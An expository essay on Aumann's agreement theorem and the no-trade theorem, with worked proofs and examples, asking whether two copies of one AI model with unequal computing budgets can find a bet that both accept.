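# Aumann's agreement theorem and the no-trade theorem for AI agents with different computing power

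## Common priors, common knowledge and Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann's agreement theorem, from Robert Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), concerns two people who start from the same probabilities and correctly update them on what each one learns. If their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, then those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have learned quite different things. In 1982 the economists Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey built on this result to prove the no-trade theorem, according to which such people will not bet against each other merely because their information differs.

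Both theorems concern agents whose reasoning takes no time or computing power. AI agents need both to reason, but they allow a cleaner version of the question than people do, because two of them can run the same model and so start from the same beliefs. If one can think a thousand times longer than the other, can they still find a bet that both want?

Something like this set-up is already routine. Users of the Claude models can choose an effort level, which, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, goes to the model with the prompt as another input to the same frozen weights. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends the top setting for the highest capability; lower settings save tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) but give up some capability. Identical weights are not quite the same as identical priors, because a language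 model's probabilities need not fit together into a single distribution, but they are probably as close as real agents get.

### The terms

A *state* is a complete description of one way the world might be. For a die under a cup, the states are the six faces. A *prior* is an agent's probability distribution over the states before it learns anything (1/6 for each face), and a *common prior* is a prior that all the agents share. An *information partition* divides the states into cells, and the agent cannot tell apart states in the same cell. Someone who will learn only whether the roll is odd or even has the cells {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. A *posterior* is the agent's probability after updating the prior on what it has learned. An agent who learns that the roll is even raises its probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3.

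A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if all the members know it, all of them know that the others know it too, and the same holds at every further level without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student knows that the instructor will be late but may think that nobody else does. Once a student says so aloud, it becomes common knowledge, although nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

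Common knowledge can change what people do. For example, two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. Both know that at least one face is messy, but neither can tell whether her own is. The cook then announces that at least one face is messy, and asks anyone who knows her own face is messy to wipe it when a bell rings. At the first bell, neither moves. A diner who saw a clean face would have wiped her own, so each can now infer that her own face is messy. At the second bell, both wipe their faces.

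The remaining terms come from game theory. In a *zero-sum game*, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The usual example is matching pennies, in which two players each show a coin. The first wins a dollar from the second if the faces match and pays the second a dollar if they differ. A bet motivated only by a difference in beliefs or information is also zero-sum, and economists call it speculative trade. A *mixed strategy* chooses among actions at random with stated probabilities, such as showing heads half the time. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed choices, because the losing player would always gain by switching. It does have one in mixed strategies, in which both players show heads with probability 1/2.

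### The theorem and its proof

Aumann proved that if two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then these posteriors are equal. Neither agent has to know the other's evidence, or even what kind of evidence it was.

Proving this requires handling the endless chain of "knows that the other knows". To do so, we build a set of states, M, starting with Agent 1's cell at the true state, which contains every state Agent 1 cannot rule out. At each of those states Agent 2 would be in some cell of its own, so Agent 1 cannot rule out that Agent 2 thinks any state in that cell possible. We add those states, then every cell of Agent 1 that overlaps them, and continue alternating between the agents until there are no new states to add. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, describes this as zigzagging between the two partitions.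 An event is common knowledge exactly when it holds at every state in M. By construction, M consists of whole cells of Agent 1's partition and also of whole cells of Agent 2's.

Now let E be the event in question and p the common prior, and suppose it is common knowledge that Agent 1's posterior for E is q₁ and Agent 2's is q₂. Agent 1's posterior is then q₁ at every state in M. So for each of Agent 1's cells B inside M,

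p(E ∩ B) = q₁ × p(B).

Add up these equations over all the cells B that make up M. The left sides sum to p(E ∩ M) and the right sides to q₁ × p(M), which gives

q₁ = p(E ∩ M) / p(M).

The same sum over Agent 2's cells gives q₂ = p(E ∩ M) / p(M). The right-hand side is the same for both agents, so q₁ = q₂.

That completes the proof, which Aumann published "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once the framework is in place. The main step is to show that each agent's posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of its cells, average to the prior probability of E given M. This holds whether or not anyone's posterior is common knowledge. Common knowledge adds only that each agent's posterior is constant across M, so it equals that average.

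### Knowing is weaker than common knowledge

Aumann used a four-state example to show that the theorem fails if the agents merely know each other's posteriors. Let the states be a, b, c and d, each with prior probability 1/4, and let E be the event that the state is a or d. Agent 1 learns whether the state is in {a, b} or in {c, d}. Agent 2 learns only whether the state is d, so its cells are {a, b, c} and {d}.

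| State | Does E hold? | Agent 1's posterior for E | Agent 2's posterior for E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | yes | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| b | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| c | no | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| d | yes | 1/2 | 1 |

Suppose the true state is a. Agent 1 knows that the state is a or b, and in both states Agent 2's posterior is 1/3. Agent 2 knows that the state is a, b or c, and in all three Agent 1's posterior is 1/2. Each agent therefore knows the other's posterior, and the two posteriors differ even though neither agent has made a mistake.

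Agent 2 cannot rule out state c. At c, Agent 1 would know only that the state is c or d, and so would not know whether Agent 2's posterior was 1/3 or 1. Agent 2 therefore does not know that Agent 1 knows Agent 2's posterior, so that posterior is not common knowledge. In the proof's notation, M contains all four states. Agent 1's posterior is 1/2 throughout M, as the proof requires. Agent 2's is 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which also averages to 1/2 but is not constant.

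Two announcements are enough to bring the agents to the same posterior. If Agent 2 announces "1/3", both agents can rule out d. Agent 1 replies "1/2", the same as before, but the reply is informative because at c, with d ruled out, Agent 1 would have said "0". Agent 2 concludes that the state is a or b and moves to 1/2. (Aumann noted that such exchanges continue until the posteriors are equal, but not how long that takes.) Before the announcements, a ticket that pays 1 if E happens and costs 0.40 might have looked like a good purchase to Agent 1 and a good sale to Agent 2. But an offer to trade reveals information much as an announcement does, which is the idea behind the no-trade theorem.

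### Where the computation hides

Aumann's model doesn't limit an agent's computing time, memory or strategy complexity. Aumann did consider mistakes in reasoning. He thought that the frequent disagreements between people who respect each other's judgment were not conclusive evidence against common priors, because these people may suspect each other of "errors in calculating posteriors". He was referring to errors caused by systematic psychological biases, but an agent without such biases can still make errors if it runs out of time.

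The largest assumption is in the definition of knowledge. In a partition model, an agent knows whatever is true at every state in its cell. Mathematical truths are true at every state, so the agent knows all of them, along with every consequence of what it knows. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. Halpern and Pucella point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that it rules out the adversary of ordinary cryptography, who knows a large number but cannot factor it. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whose account of common knowledge the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews, acknowledged the problem and gave each real agent an imaginary "smooth-reasoner" counterpart that draws every conclusion without limits of time or memory. She remarked that Aumann is committed to something similar.

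This matters for the two copies of one model. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) considers a choice between 0.6 for certain and a ticket that pays the value, 0 or 1, of a binary digit of π so remote that nobody can compute it. If the digit is no more predictable than a coin flip, the sensible choice is surely the 0.6, yet standard Bayesian theory implies only that one should calculate the digit. The same problem arises with a nearer digit that the long-thinking copy can compute and the short-thinking copy cannot. Aumann's model cannot treat this as a difference in information, though that is the natural description, because the digit is the same in every state and both agents' posteriors for "it is a 1" are already 0 or already 1. The theorem does not show that the two copies will agree about the digit, because the model cannot represent a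 copy that is unsure of it.

In one alternative that Halpern and Pucella review, an agent knows a fact if its algorithm returns "Yes" when queried about it. What the agent knows then depends on how long the algorithm may run. This seems right, and it fits an observation in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that no sharp line separates the facts one knows right away from those one could know after significant thought.

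Even an agent that knows all the relevant mathematics has to compute its posterior. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, starts with an easy case. A disease affects 0.1% of people, and a test is ten times as likely to come up positive for those who have it, so a positive result raises the probability of disease to about 1%. With five tests whose errors are correlated, the agent needs to know how all the tests depend on each other. Five tests have 32 possible patterns of results, and each further test doubles that number. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* states the problem generally. If n bits describe a state, Aumann's agents have a prior over 2ⁿ states, and they have to take expectations over it and update it. At n = 10,000, no physical computer could list the states.

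The proof tolerates small mistakes. Suppose each agent announces one number throughout M, and that number is within 0.01 of its exact posterior in every cell. Then each number is also within 0.01 of the average posterior over M, which is the same for both agents, so the two announcements differ by at most 0.02. Errors in different cells may even cancel, since only the average matters. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) use this kind of tolerance. They object that the agreement literature assumes correct posteriors even though computing them may be intractable. They instead require a form of calibration, which means that events given probability p happen in about a fraction p of cases. But an agent with far too little computing power for the problem may make large errors that all go in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove these.

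To learn anything from Agent 1's reply of "1/2", Agent 2 also had to work out what Agent 1 *would have* said at c. This is easy with four states, but Aumann's other illustration shows how the calculation grows. Two people start with a uniform prior over the bias of a coin and privately toss it a few times. Someone who has seen a single head gives probability 2/3 to heads on the next toss, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. A listener who hears "2/3" and does not know the number of tosses has to weigh every record that could have produced it.

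With many agents, the problem can become very hard. Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard*, studied agents on a network who repeatedly tell their neighbours which of two states they think is more likely. The first two rounds are easy to interpret, but after that, computing an agent's correct opinion is in the worst case as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Even telling whether the correct posterior is almost 0 or almost 1 is just as hard, so approximation does not help. An earlier paper by the same group, *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (2017), has a somewhat weaker hardness result that covers agents who reveal their full posteriors. Both results concern worst cases, on networks designed to encode hard logic problems, and Hązła and colleagues note that more favourable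 results exist for two agents. The results are good evidence that Bayesian agreement is not computationally easy in general, but weak evidence about a pair of AI agents discussing a price.

Finally, each agent must be able to rely on the other having done all this correctly. Aumann's agents have common knowledge of each other's partitions, because the description of a state includes what each agent learns in it. They also need common knowledge that both update by Bayes' rule. Without it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes, each can attribute a disagreement to the other having updated wrongly. When copies have unequal computing budgets, that is often the most plausible explanation, at least for the long-thinking copy. The short-thinking copy has good reason to take the other's opinion seriously, but to draw the exact inference from it, it would need to know what the long-thinking copy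 would have concluded in each of the other states, and it lacks the budget to calculate this. An approximation may be enough. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) explicitly requires its computationally bounded agents to have a limited ability to reason about other agents' probabilities, and its proof still holds if they can only estimate the answers, provided they can do so in polynomial time.

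## The no-trade theorem of Milgrom and Stokey, step by step

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, start by asking whether a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season should use it to speculate in grain futures. They conclude that he cannot profit from the report if all the traders are fully rational and have already made every trade they had some other reason to make. The only motive left is the hope of a favourable bet. If the others agree to their side of a bet, at least one trader should conclude that his own side is a bad one. Like Aumann, Milgrom and Stokey set no limit on anyone's computing time, memory or strategy complexity.

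### The theorem

In their model a state has two parts. The first, θ, covers everything that affects what people own or want, such as the size of the harvest. The second, x, covers everything else, including signals such as the report, and matters only as evidence about θ. A trade lists what each trader gives or receives at each value of θ. It is feasible if the amounts balance and nobody gives away more than he has.

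The theorem has four conditions:

- The traders are at least weakly risk-averse, which means that none of them prefers a gamble to its average payoff for certain.
- Before the signals arrive, the allocation is Pareto-optimal: no feasible trade would make someone better off and nobody worse off. A round of trading on complete, competitive markets would produce such an allocation.
- The traders' beliefs are *concordant*. Given any θ, they all assign the same probability to each signal.
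- At the time of the trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible and that each trader likes it at least as much as no trade.

Every trader is therefore indifferent between the trade and no trade. If all of them are strictly risk-averse, the trade is zero.

Having concordant beliefs is a weaker condition than having a common prior. Two traders may disagree about how likely a good harvest is, as long as they agree on how likely this report would be if the harvest were good and how likely it would be if the harvest were bad. They will already have bet on their disagreement in the earlier round. The report then multiplies both traders' odds by the same factor, so it gives them no new reason to bet.

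### The proof

The argument is shortest for a money bet between two risk-neutral agents, A and B, with a common prior p. Morris (2020), in *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, credits this case to James Sebenius and John Geanakoplos. Let f be the amount that A receives from B in each state, and let M be the set from Aumann's proof, which consists of whole cells of both agents' partitions. If it is common knowledge that both accept, A expects at least zero in each of its cells inside M. Adding up over those cells gives

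Σ p(ω) f(ω) ≥ 0, summed over the states ω in M.

B receives −f and expects at least zero in each of its cells, so the same sum is at most zero. The sum is therefore zero, so neither agent can expect a strict gain in any cell.

The general theorem also has to handle goods other than money, attitudes to risk and different odds on θ. Milgrom and Stokey do this by turning a trade made after the signals into one the traders could have made before them. Suppose everyone accepts a trade t and someone strictly gains. Before the signals arrive, the traders could have planned to carry out t if the state is in M and otherwise do nothing. Every trader likes t at least as much as no trade in each of his cells inside M. Every trader would therefore have liked this plan at least as much as doing nothing, and one would have strictly preferred it.

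The plan depends on the signals, because they help to determine whether the state is in M. To remove this dependence, replace the plan with its average at each θ:

t**(θ) = t(θ) × p(M | θ).

The trade t** is the original trade t scaled down by p(M | θ), the chance that the signals put the state in M. All the traders calculate the same p(M | θ) because their beliefs are concordant, so the scaled-down amounts still balance. The traders are also risk-averse, so each likes t** at least as much as a gamble between all of t and none of it. So t** was available before the signals and would have made someone better off and nobody worse off, which contradicts the assumption that the allocation was Pareto-optimal.

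If traders are strictly risk-averse, the only trade that can leave everyone indifferent is the zero trade. A trader who is indifferent between no trade and a non-zero trade t** strictly prefers half of t** to both, and half of t** would again have been an improvement.

### A bet worked by hand

Suppose four states are equally likely, and A and B can agree to the following bet.

| State | A receives | B receives | A's cell | B's cell |
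| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3 | −3 | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 2 | −2 | +2 | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 3 | −3 | +3 | {3, 4} | {1, 2, 3} |
| 4 | +4 | −4 | {3, 4} | {4} |

If each agent considers only its own information, A accepts the bet in every state, because its average payoff is +0.5 in both of its cells. B refuses in state 4, where it would lose 4 for certain. B accepts in the other three states, because its average payoff is (−3 + 2 + 3)/3, or about +0.67. Both therefore accept in states 1, 2 and 3.

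Now suppose A takes B's answer into account. If A is in the cell {3, 4} and B accepts, the state must be 3 and A would lose 3, so A refuses in that cell. In the cell {1, 2}, B would accept in either state, so A learns nothing from B's acceptance and still expects +0.5.

B can work this out too. If A accepts only in states 1 and 2, B will never collect the 3 that made the bet attractive. B's average payoff over the two states where the bet goes through is (−3 + 2)/2 = −0.5, so B refuses as well. (If B stops before this last step, it accepts and loses.)

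The partitions are the same as in Aumann's four-state example, so M again contains all four states. B's average gain over these states is −0.5, so B cannot expect to gain in every one of its cells. Its acceptance therefore could not have been common knowledge.

Milgrom and Stokey's example has five possible signals. At the middle signal, each agent at first gives itself a 2/3 chance of winning the bet. Each then rules out the signals at which the other would refuse, working inward from both ends, until only the middle signal remains. The true chances there are even, so risk-neutral agents are indifferent, as the theorem allows, and slightly risk-averse agents refuse.

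*Trade and Information* (Morris, 2009) distinguishes two ways agents can fall short of common knowledge. Knowing the relevant fact, and knowing that the others know it, is not enough to prevent trade if this continues only to a fixed depth. It is nearly enough if everyone gives the fact a probability of at least p, close to 1, gives at least p to everyone doing so, and so on without end. This second condition covers agents that are almost sure of each other's reasoning at every level, but not agents that carry the reasoning through only a few levels.

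### What prices reveal

Prices can reflect news even if nobody trades on it. Milgrom and Stokey suppose that markets open once before traders receive their signals and again afterwards. They show that there is always an equilibrium in which the change in relative prices reveals all the relevant information that the traders have between them.

Suppose a ticket paying 1 after a good harvest and a ticket paying 1 after a bad one each cost 0.50 at first. The traders' combined signals are twice as likely if the harvest is good as if it is bad. When the market reopens, the first ticket costs twice as much as the second, about 0.67 against 0.33. A trader who initially put the chance of a good harvest at 60% doubles his odds from 3 to 2 to 3 to 1, which is 75%. He doesn't need to know anyone else's wealth, tastes or prior. With only the new prices, he would need all three to separate the news from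 the other influences on supply and demand.

Other equilibria may exist in which prices reveal less. Even then, under slightly stronger conditions, the price change "swamps" each trader's own signal, so a trader who has seen the prices change would reach the same posterior without his signal.

Earlier economists had argued that a trader who is small relative to the market could profit from private information while barely moving prices. Milgrom and Stokey reply that a trader with new information is never small. They acknowledge that this leaves the puzzle of why anyone gathers information if nobody can profit from it, and they thought that only a model of how prices form could solve it. Their theorem describes what must be true once a trade is agreed, but doesn't cover the bargaining that leads up to it.

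### What the theorem leaves open

The second condition rules out all gains from trade. If a buyer values an object more than its owner does, the two may trade even though one of them might know something bad about it. A model in Morris's 2009 talk shows how the gain from trade compares with this risk. To use illustrative numbers, suppose an object is normally worth 101 to the buyer and 99 to the seller, and the price is 100, so each gains 1. Sometimes it is worth 20 less to both and only the seller knows, and equally often it is worth 20 more and only the buyer knows. An uninformed buyer who accepts gains 1 in the normal case and loses 19 if the seller has bad news. This is adverse selection, in which the better informed party is keenest on the trades that are bad for the other side. If the chance of bad news is 5%, the buyer's expected gain is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 19 = 0. The trade can go ahead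 if the chance is lower than that, but the uninformed side should refuse if it is higher.

Different priors can also produce trade, especially if the agents disagree about what a signal means. In another of Morris's examples, two states are equally likely and only Alice sees a signal about which one holds. She thinks the signal is right with probability 3/4, and Bob thinks 2/3. They agree that Alice will name a state, and that Bob will pay her $24 if she is right and she will pay him $60 if she is wrong. Alice expects 3/4 × 24 − 1/4 × 60 = $3. Bob expects 1/3 × 60 − 2/3 × 24 = $4. They can know all this about each other and still want the bet, because their beliefs are not concordant. Two copies of one model could be in the same position if the copy that computes for longer assigns its result a higher probability of being right than the other copy does.

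Not every difference in priors leads to trade. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, gives the exact conditions on beliefs that rule out trade in several trading environments. When different priors do lead to zero-sum trade, its direction follows the disagreement rather than the private information, according to *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*.

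Some traders have motives outside the bet itself. In *A Model of Rational Speculative Trade*, agents who are unsure of their own skill meet in random pairs and decide whether to buy, sell or abstain. Each trade is zero-sum, but the result helps an agent learn whether its signals are good, which is useful in later trades. Morris points out that the most cited models of financial markets all have to add a reason to trade other than information. He also thinks real markets have too much trade to explain without differences in belief, and concludes that models of them should drop the common prior.

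### Without a common prior, some bet exists

A common prior is also necessary for ruling out every bet. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) states that, for any finite set of states, either a single prior could have produced all the agents' posteriors or there is a bet from which every agent expects a strict gain in every state, but not both.

In their example, A again has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and thinks the two states in each cell are equally likely. B has the cells {1, 4} and {2, 3}. B thinks states 1 and 4 are equally likely when it is in the first cell, and is certain of state 2 when it is in the second. A common prior would have to give equal probability to states 1 and 2, to states 3 and 4, and to states 1 and 4, and zero probability to state 3. All four probabilities would then be zero, which is impossible because they must sum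 to 1.

So there must be a bet that both accept. For example, A could receive 2, −1, 4 and −3 from B in states 1, 2, 3 and 4. A expects to gain 0.5 in either cell, and B expects to gain 0.5 in {1, 4} and 1 in {2, 3}. Both accept in every state, so accepting reveals nothing, and neither can begin the reasoning that ruled out the earlier bet.

The proof that a bet always exists is geometric. The priors that could have produced A's posteriors form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two priors in the set is also in it. The same is true for B. If the two sets share a point, that point is a common prior. If they don't, a flat surface separates them, and the numbers that define the surface are the payoffs of a bet. The bet has positive expected value under every prior in A's set and negative expected value under every prior in B's, so B is willing to take the other side. Morris first proved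 the result in his 1991 thesis, though he notes that Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle had implicitly shown it a year earlier.

Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, gives a different test for a common prior. Take A's expectation of some quantity, then B's expectation of A's expectation, then A's expectation of that, and so on. The sequence always converges to a single value. A and B have a common prior only if, for every quantity, the sequence that starts with B's expectation converges to the same value (given that M contains every state and nobody rules out the true one).

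*No Trade Under Verifiable Information* (Galanis, 2025) gives an example that fails this test. An asset pays +1 in states 1 and 4 and −1 in states 2 and 3. A learns whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and B learns whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. A's prior is (1/6, 1/3, 1/3, 1/6) and B's is (1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/3). Whatever each learns privately, A values the asset at −1/3 and B values it at +1/3. The sequence that starts with A therefore stays at −1/3, and the one that starts with B stays at +1/3. B buys the asset from A, although they could identify the state by pooling what they know.

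The "common prior" in these results need not be a belief that anyone started with. Hellman and Pintér describe two agents who begin with different priors but reach exactly the posteriors that a common prior would have given them, so they have nothing to bet on. If the prior need not be a real starting point, the no-trade theorem can look circular. As Morris puts the problem, if "common prior" just means that the agents cannot have common knowledge that they are willing to trade, the theorem is a tautology. The objection has less force for two copies of one model, because they did share a starting point, and one can describe it without mentioning trade.

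However, a common prior does little to prevent trade between agents that cannot calculate their posteriors exactly. Their approximate posteriors may well fit no common prior, in which case some bet would look good to both. The theorem does not guarantee that the gain is large or that anyone can find the bet, and the payoffs may have to depend on the agents' beliefs as well as on the outcome. Morris shows that if each agent's payoff can depend only on the outcome and its own information, a weaker kind of consistency between their beliefs is enough to rule out trade.

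### Ruling out agreement for any priors

Galanis asks what the agents would have to know for trade to be impossible whatever their priors. His condition is that some agent knows in one state in M that the asset's value is below a certain threshold, and knows in another state in M that it is above that threshold. An oil expert who tests a well might be in this position. The expert's valuation must then differ between the two states, whatever the expert's prior, so it cannot be common knowledge. If no agent meets the condition and the asset pays a different amount in each state, some priors will always give the agents constant but different valuations.

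This result is elegant but rules out less than its name suggests. Galanis counts something as a trade only if the agents' exact valuations are common knowledge and differ, but agents can agree on a price without common knowledge of their valuations. Suppose a ticket pays 1, 2, 3 or 4, and A learns whether the payoff is in the lower or upper pair. The condition holds, with a threshold of 2.5. Suppose also that A's prior puts 90% of each pair's probability on the smaller payoff, so A values the ticket at 1.1 or 3.1, while B learns nothing and values it at 3.9. A is then happy to sell at 3.5 in every state and B is happy to buy. This can be common knowledge even though B doesn't know which valuation A holds.

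The protection can also disappear as the agents talk. Galanis adds a fifth state to his example, in which the asset pays 5 and A knows it. The condition holds at first, but once A announces a valuation other than 5, both agents rule out the fifth state and return to the original disagreement, which no further announcement resolves.

### Accepting at different moments

The theorem requires common knowledge at the time of the trade, but two computers rarely accept at the same instant, and one may take far longer to decide. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) explain in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that new common knowledge has to reach everyone simultaneously. If a fact is common knowledge, everyone knows that it is, so nobody can find this out before the others do.

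Suppose Alice sends Bob a message that takes one or two seconds to arrive, and Bob cannot tell when she sent it. After two seconds, Alice knows he has it. But Bob may have only just received it and may think it left one second ago, in which case Alice would not yet be sure it had arrived. Each further level of "knows that the other knows" takes another second, so the infinite chain is never complete. Replies don't help as long as the delay in each direction remains uncertain. Read strictly, the no-trade theorem would then not apply to most electronic trades, because its fourth condition could never be met.

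Gonczarowski and Moses define common knowledge relative to events rather than to a single moment. A fact is common knowledge between Alice as she clicks "accept" and Bob as he clicks "accept" if each knows it when clicking, each knows when clicking that the other knows it when clicking, and so on without end. The two clicks can be milliseconds or years apart. They prove a version of Aumann's theorem for this definition, using the same sum over cells, except that each cell now describes what an agent knows at its own click. The agents' probabilities must concern something that does not change between the clicks, such as whether it rains in New York on a given date. "It rains today" does not qualify if one agent clicks on Monday and the other on Tuesday. They say that the no-trade theorem extends in the same way, but only sketch the argument. The extension is very plausible, since the original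 no-trade proof also works cell by cell.

The new definition does require that in every possible history, either both events happen at some time or neither does. An ordinary offer doesn't meet this requirement, because an agent that posts a price doesn't know whether anyone will take it. A confirmation can fix this if the system guarantees delivery. Bob's acceptance and Alice's receipt of the confirmation then meet the requirement, and the theorem can apply to them, provided that Alice still wants the deal when she reads the confirmation. If messages can get lost, common knowledge fails under the new definition as well.

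A difference in speed does not by itself make speculative trade possible. A slow agent can take an hour to consider an offer that a fast one made in a millisecond, and the argument still holds if each has drawn every conclusion it can from its information by the time it commits. An agent that must commit before it has finished calculating does not satisfy that assumption.

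## Treating extra computing power as private information

The simplest way to apply the classic theorems to an agent that must commit before it finishes a calculation is to treat the result as information it lacks. An agent that did finish is then just better informed, like the grain trader with his private crop report, and the theorems already cover traders like him. In this treatment, the agents lack computing time. Each can reason freely about the bet itself, but only one may have had time to run a long calculation beforehand.

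### What a shared prior leaves open

Once a 300-digit number is written out in full, there is nothing left to observe that would help determine whether it is prime. A computer can settle the question in well under a second, but an agent that cannot run the test has to rely on cruder facts. About one in 690 numbers of that length is prime, so 1/690 is a reasonable starting probability. If the agent notices that the last digit is a 7, it can rule out divisibility by 2 and 5, which raises the probability to about 1/276. Two agents with the same beliefs about everything observable can therefore assign different probabilities if one carries the calculation further than the other.

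*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this logical uncertainty. An agent may be certain of a mathematical description that picks out its universe exactly and still be unsure of most of what follows from it. Aumann's agents are logically omniscient, so they cannot be in this position. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) points out that neither can any agent whose beliefs obey ordinary probability theory. Similarly, under the usual measures of information, a deterministic calculation adds essentially nothing to its input. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by defining information relative to the observer's computing resources, so the same data can look random to one observer and structured to another.

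### Computations as signals

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested a way to allow for logical uncertainty, and *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew, 2020) develops it. A world is *personally possible* for an agent if the agent has not yet ruled it out by looking or by reasoning. Before the agent tests the 300-digit number, the number is prime in some of its personally possible worlds and composite in others, although one of these groups is logically impossible. Running the test eliminates the impossible group, just as looking under the cup eliminates five faces of a die.

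The usual objection is that such an agent will accept bets that are certain to lose. If the number is composite, an agent that gives probability 1/276 to "prime" will pay up to 1/276 for a ticket that cannot pay out. Hacking replied that a bet is irrational only if it loses in every world the agent has not ruled out, and this ticket pays in some of those worlds. Pettigrew shows that the standard arguments for updating by Bayes' rule still hold after this change, with a slight generalisation for agents that have no probabilities for some of the worlds they eliminate. An agent should therefore update on the result of a computation in the same way as on any other evidence.

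The statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent should expect free information to improve its decisions, or at worst leave them unchanged. Pettigrew concludes that an agent ought to compute whenever the expected improvement outweighs the time and other resources used. An agent that could compute without using any resources ought to know all of logic, so Aumann's agents are the limiting case.

Halpern and Pass (2011) formalize this idea in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*. They add a second part to each state, which records what every available program would output and how long it would take. Some of these states are impossible, because in them a composite number counts as prime. In their example, an agent wins $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. It should answer only if its chance of being right is above 50.05%.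 "Not prime" is a good answer without any test if the number was drawn at random, but if primes and composites are equally likely, the agent needs a program it can trust.

Halpern and Pass also use their framework to calculate the value of computation. Suppose a safe has a combination of 40 binary digits and holds a secret worth $1 million. An agent with time to try 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, has roughly one chance in a million of opening it, which is worth about $1. If someone tells the agent the first 20 digits, it has time to try every remaining combination and is sure to open the safe. In standard theory this tip has no value, because it doesn't change the probability of any possible secret. In their framework it is worth almost $1 million. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) applies the same formula to buying a more powerful computer.

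With the states extended in this way, the long-thinking copy of a model has a finer information partition than the short-thinking copy. If the two copies share a prior over the extended states, Aumann's proof works unchanged, because it only adds up probabilities over cells and does not depend on what the cells describe. Only the short-thinking copy has to update to reach agreement, because the long-thinking copy already has all of the other's information. Suppose the long-thinking copy announces a posterior of 0.9. Its posterior is 0.9 in every cell that could have led to this announcement, so the short-thinking copy's average over those cells is also 0.9, and it should adopt that posterior.

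The no-trade theorem carries over in the same way, and one of its early illustrations was already about computation. *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (Tirole, 1982) describes a seminar speaker who states a proposition whose truth is in doubt. Listeners who know nothing about it won't bet with the speaker, who has already worked on the topic, but a listener who has thought of a counterexample will. The speaker can deduce that only such listeners would accept a bet, and so doesn't want one either. If the proposition is mathematical, nobody in the room has observed anything the others haven't, and the speaker and the listener with the counterexample have an advantage because of the thinking they have done.

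*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects to this approach. It calls it a fallacy to treat the outputs of deterministic computations as random events, and lists Halpern and Pass among those whose agents do so. It prefers logical induction, a theory in which a reasoner's beliefs behave like prices in a market. The objection seems less damaging to the no-trade argument than it sounds, because the proof requires a prior that both agents update but does not require the computation's answer to be random in any deeper sense.

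A more serious difficulty, which *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) acknowledges, is that working out the probabilities is itself a computation. A prior over the outputs of all programs would be even larger than Aumann's prior over all states of the world, and no real agent could store or update it. *Algorithmic Rationality* suggests starting each player with a small set of programs whose behaviour and running time the player understands. This makes the treatment convincing for a bet that depends on one well-understood calculation, but much less so for a bet that depends on everything a language model might think of if it had longer.

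### A contract on a hard bit

A single hard calculation can show how the theorem works here. Suppose a contract pays 1 if a bit is 1, and 0 otherwise. The bit might be the next output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string. By the standard definition, which Finzi and colleagues review, no program that runs in polynomial time can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but much of cryptography depends on them. An agent with an enormous compute budget could try every seed. Before any computation, both agents give the bit a 50% chance of being 1.

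With probability q, the buyer has computed the bit and buys only if the bit is 1. Otherwise, the buyer has not computed the bit and buys for another reason, such as to insure against a loss it would suffer if the bit were 1. The seller has not computed the bit and cannot tell which kind of buyer it faces.

A buyer who knows that the bit is 1 turns up with probability q/2. A buyer with an outside reason turns up with probability 1 − q, and for half of these the bit is 1. So

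P(buyer accepts) = q/2 + (1 − q) = (2 − q)/2

P(buyer accepts and the bit is 1) = q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2.

Dividing the second line by the first gives the contract's expected payout when the buyer wants it:

1/(2 − q).

The seller should accept no less than this amount. A buyer who has not computed the bit still expects a payout of 0.50, so it will pay the seller's price only if its outside reason for trading is worth at least the difference between that price and 0.50.

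| q | Seller's lowest price | Benefit the outside reason must provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

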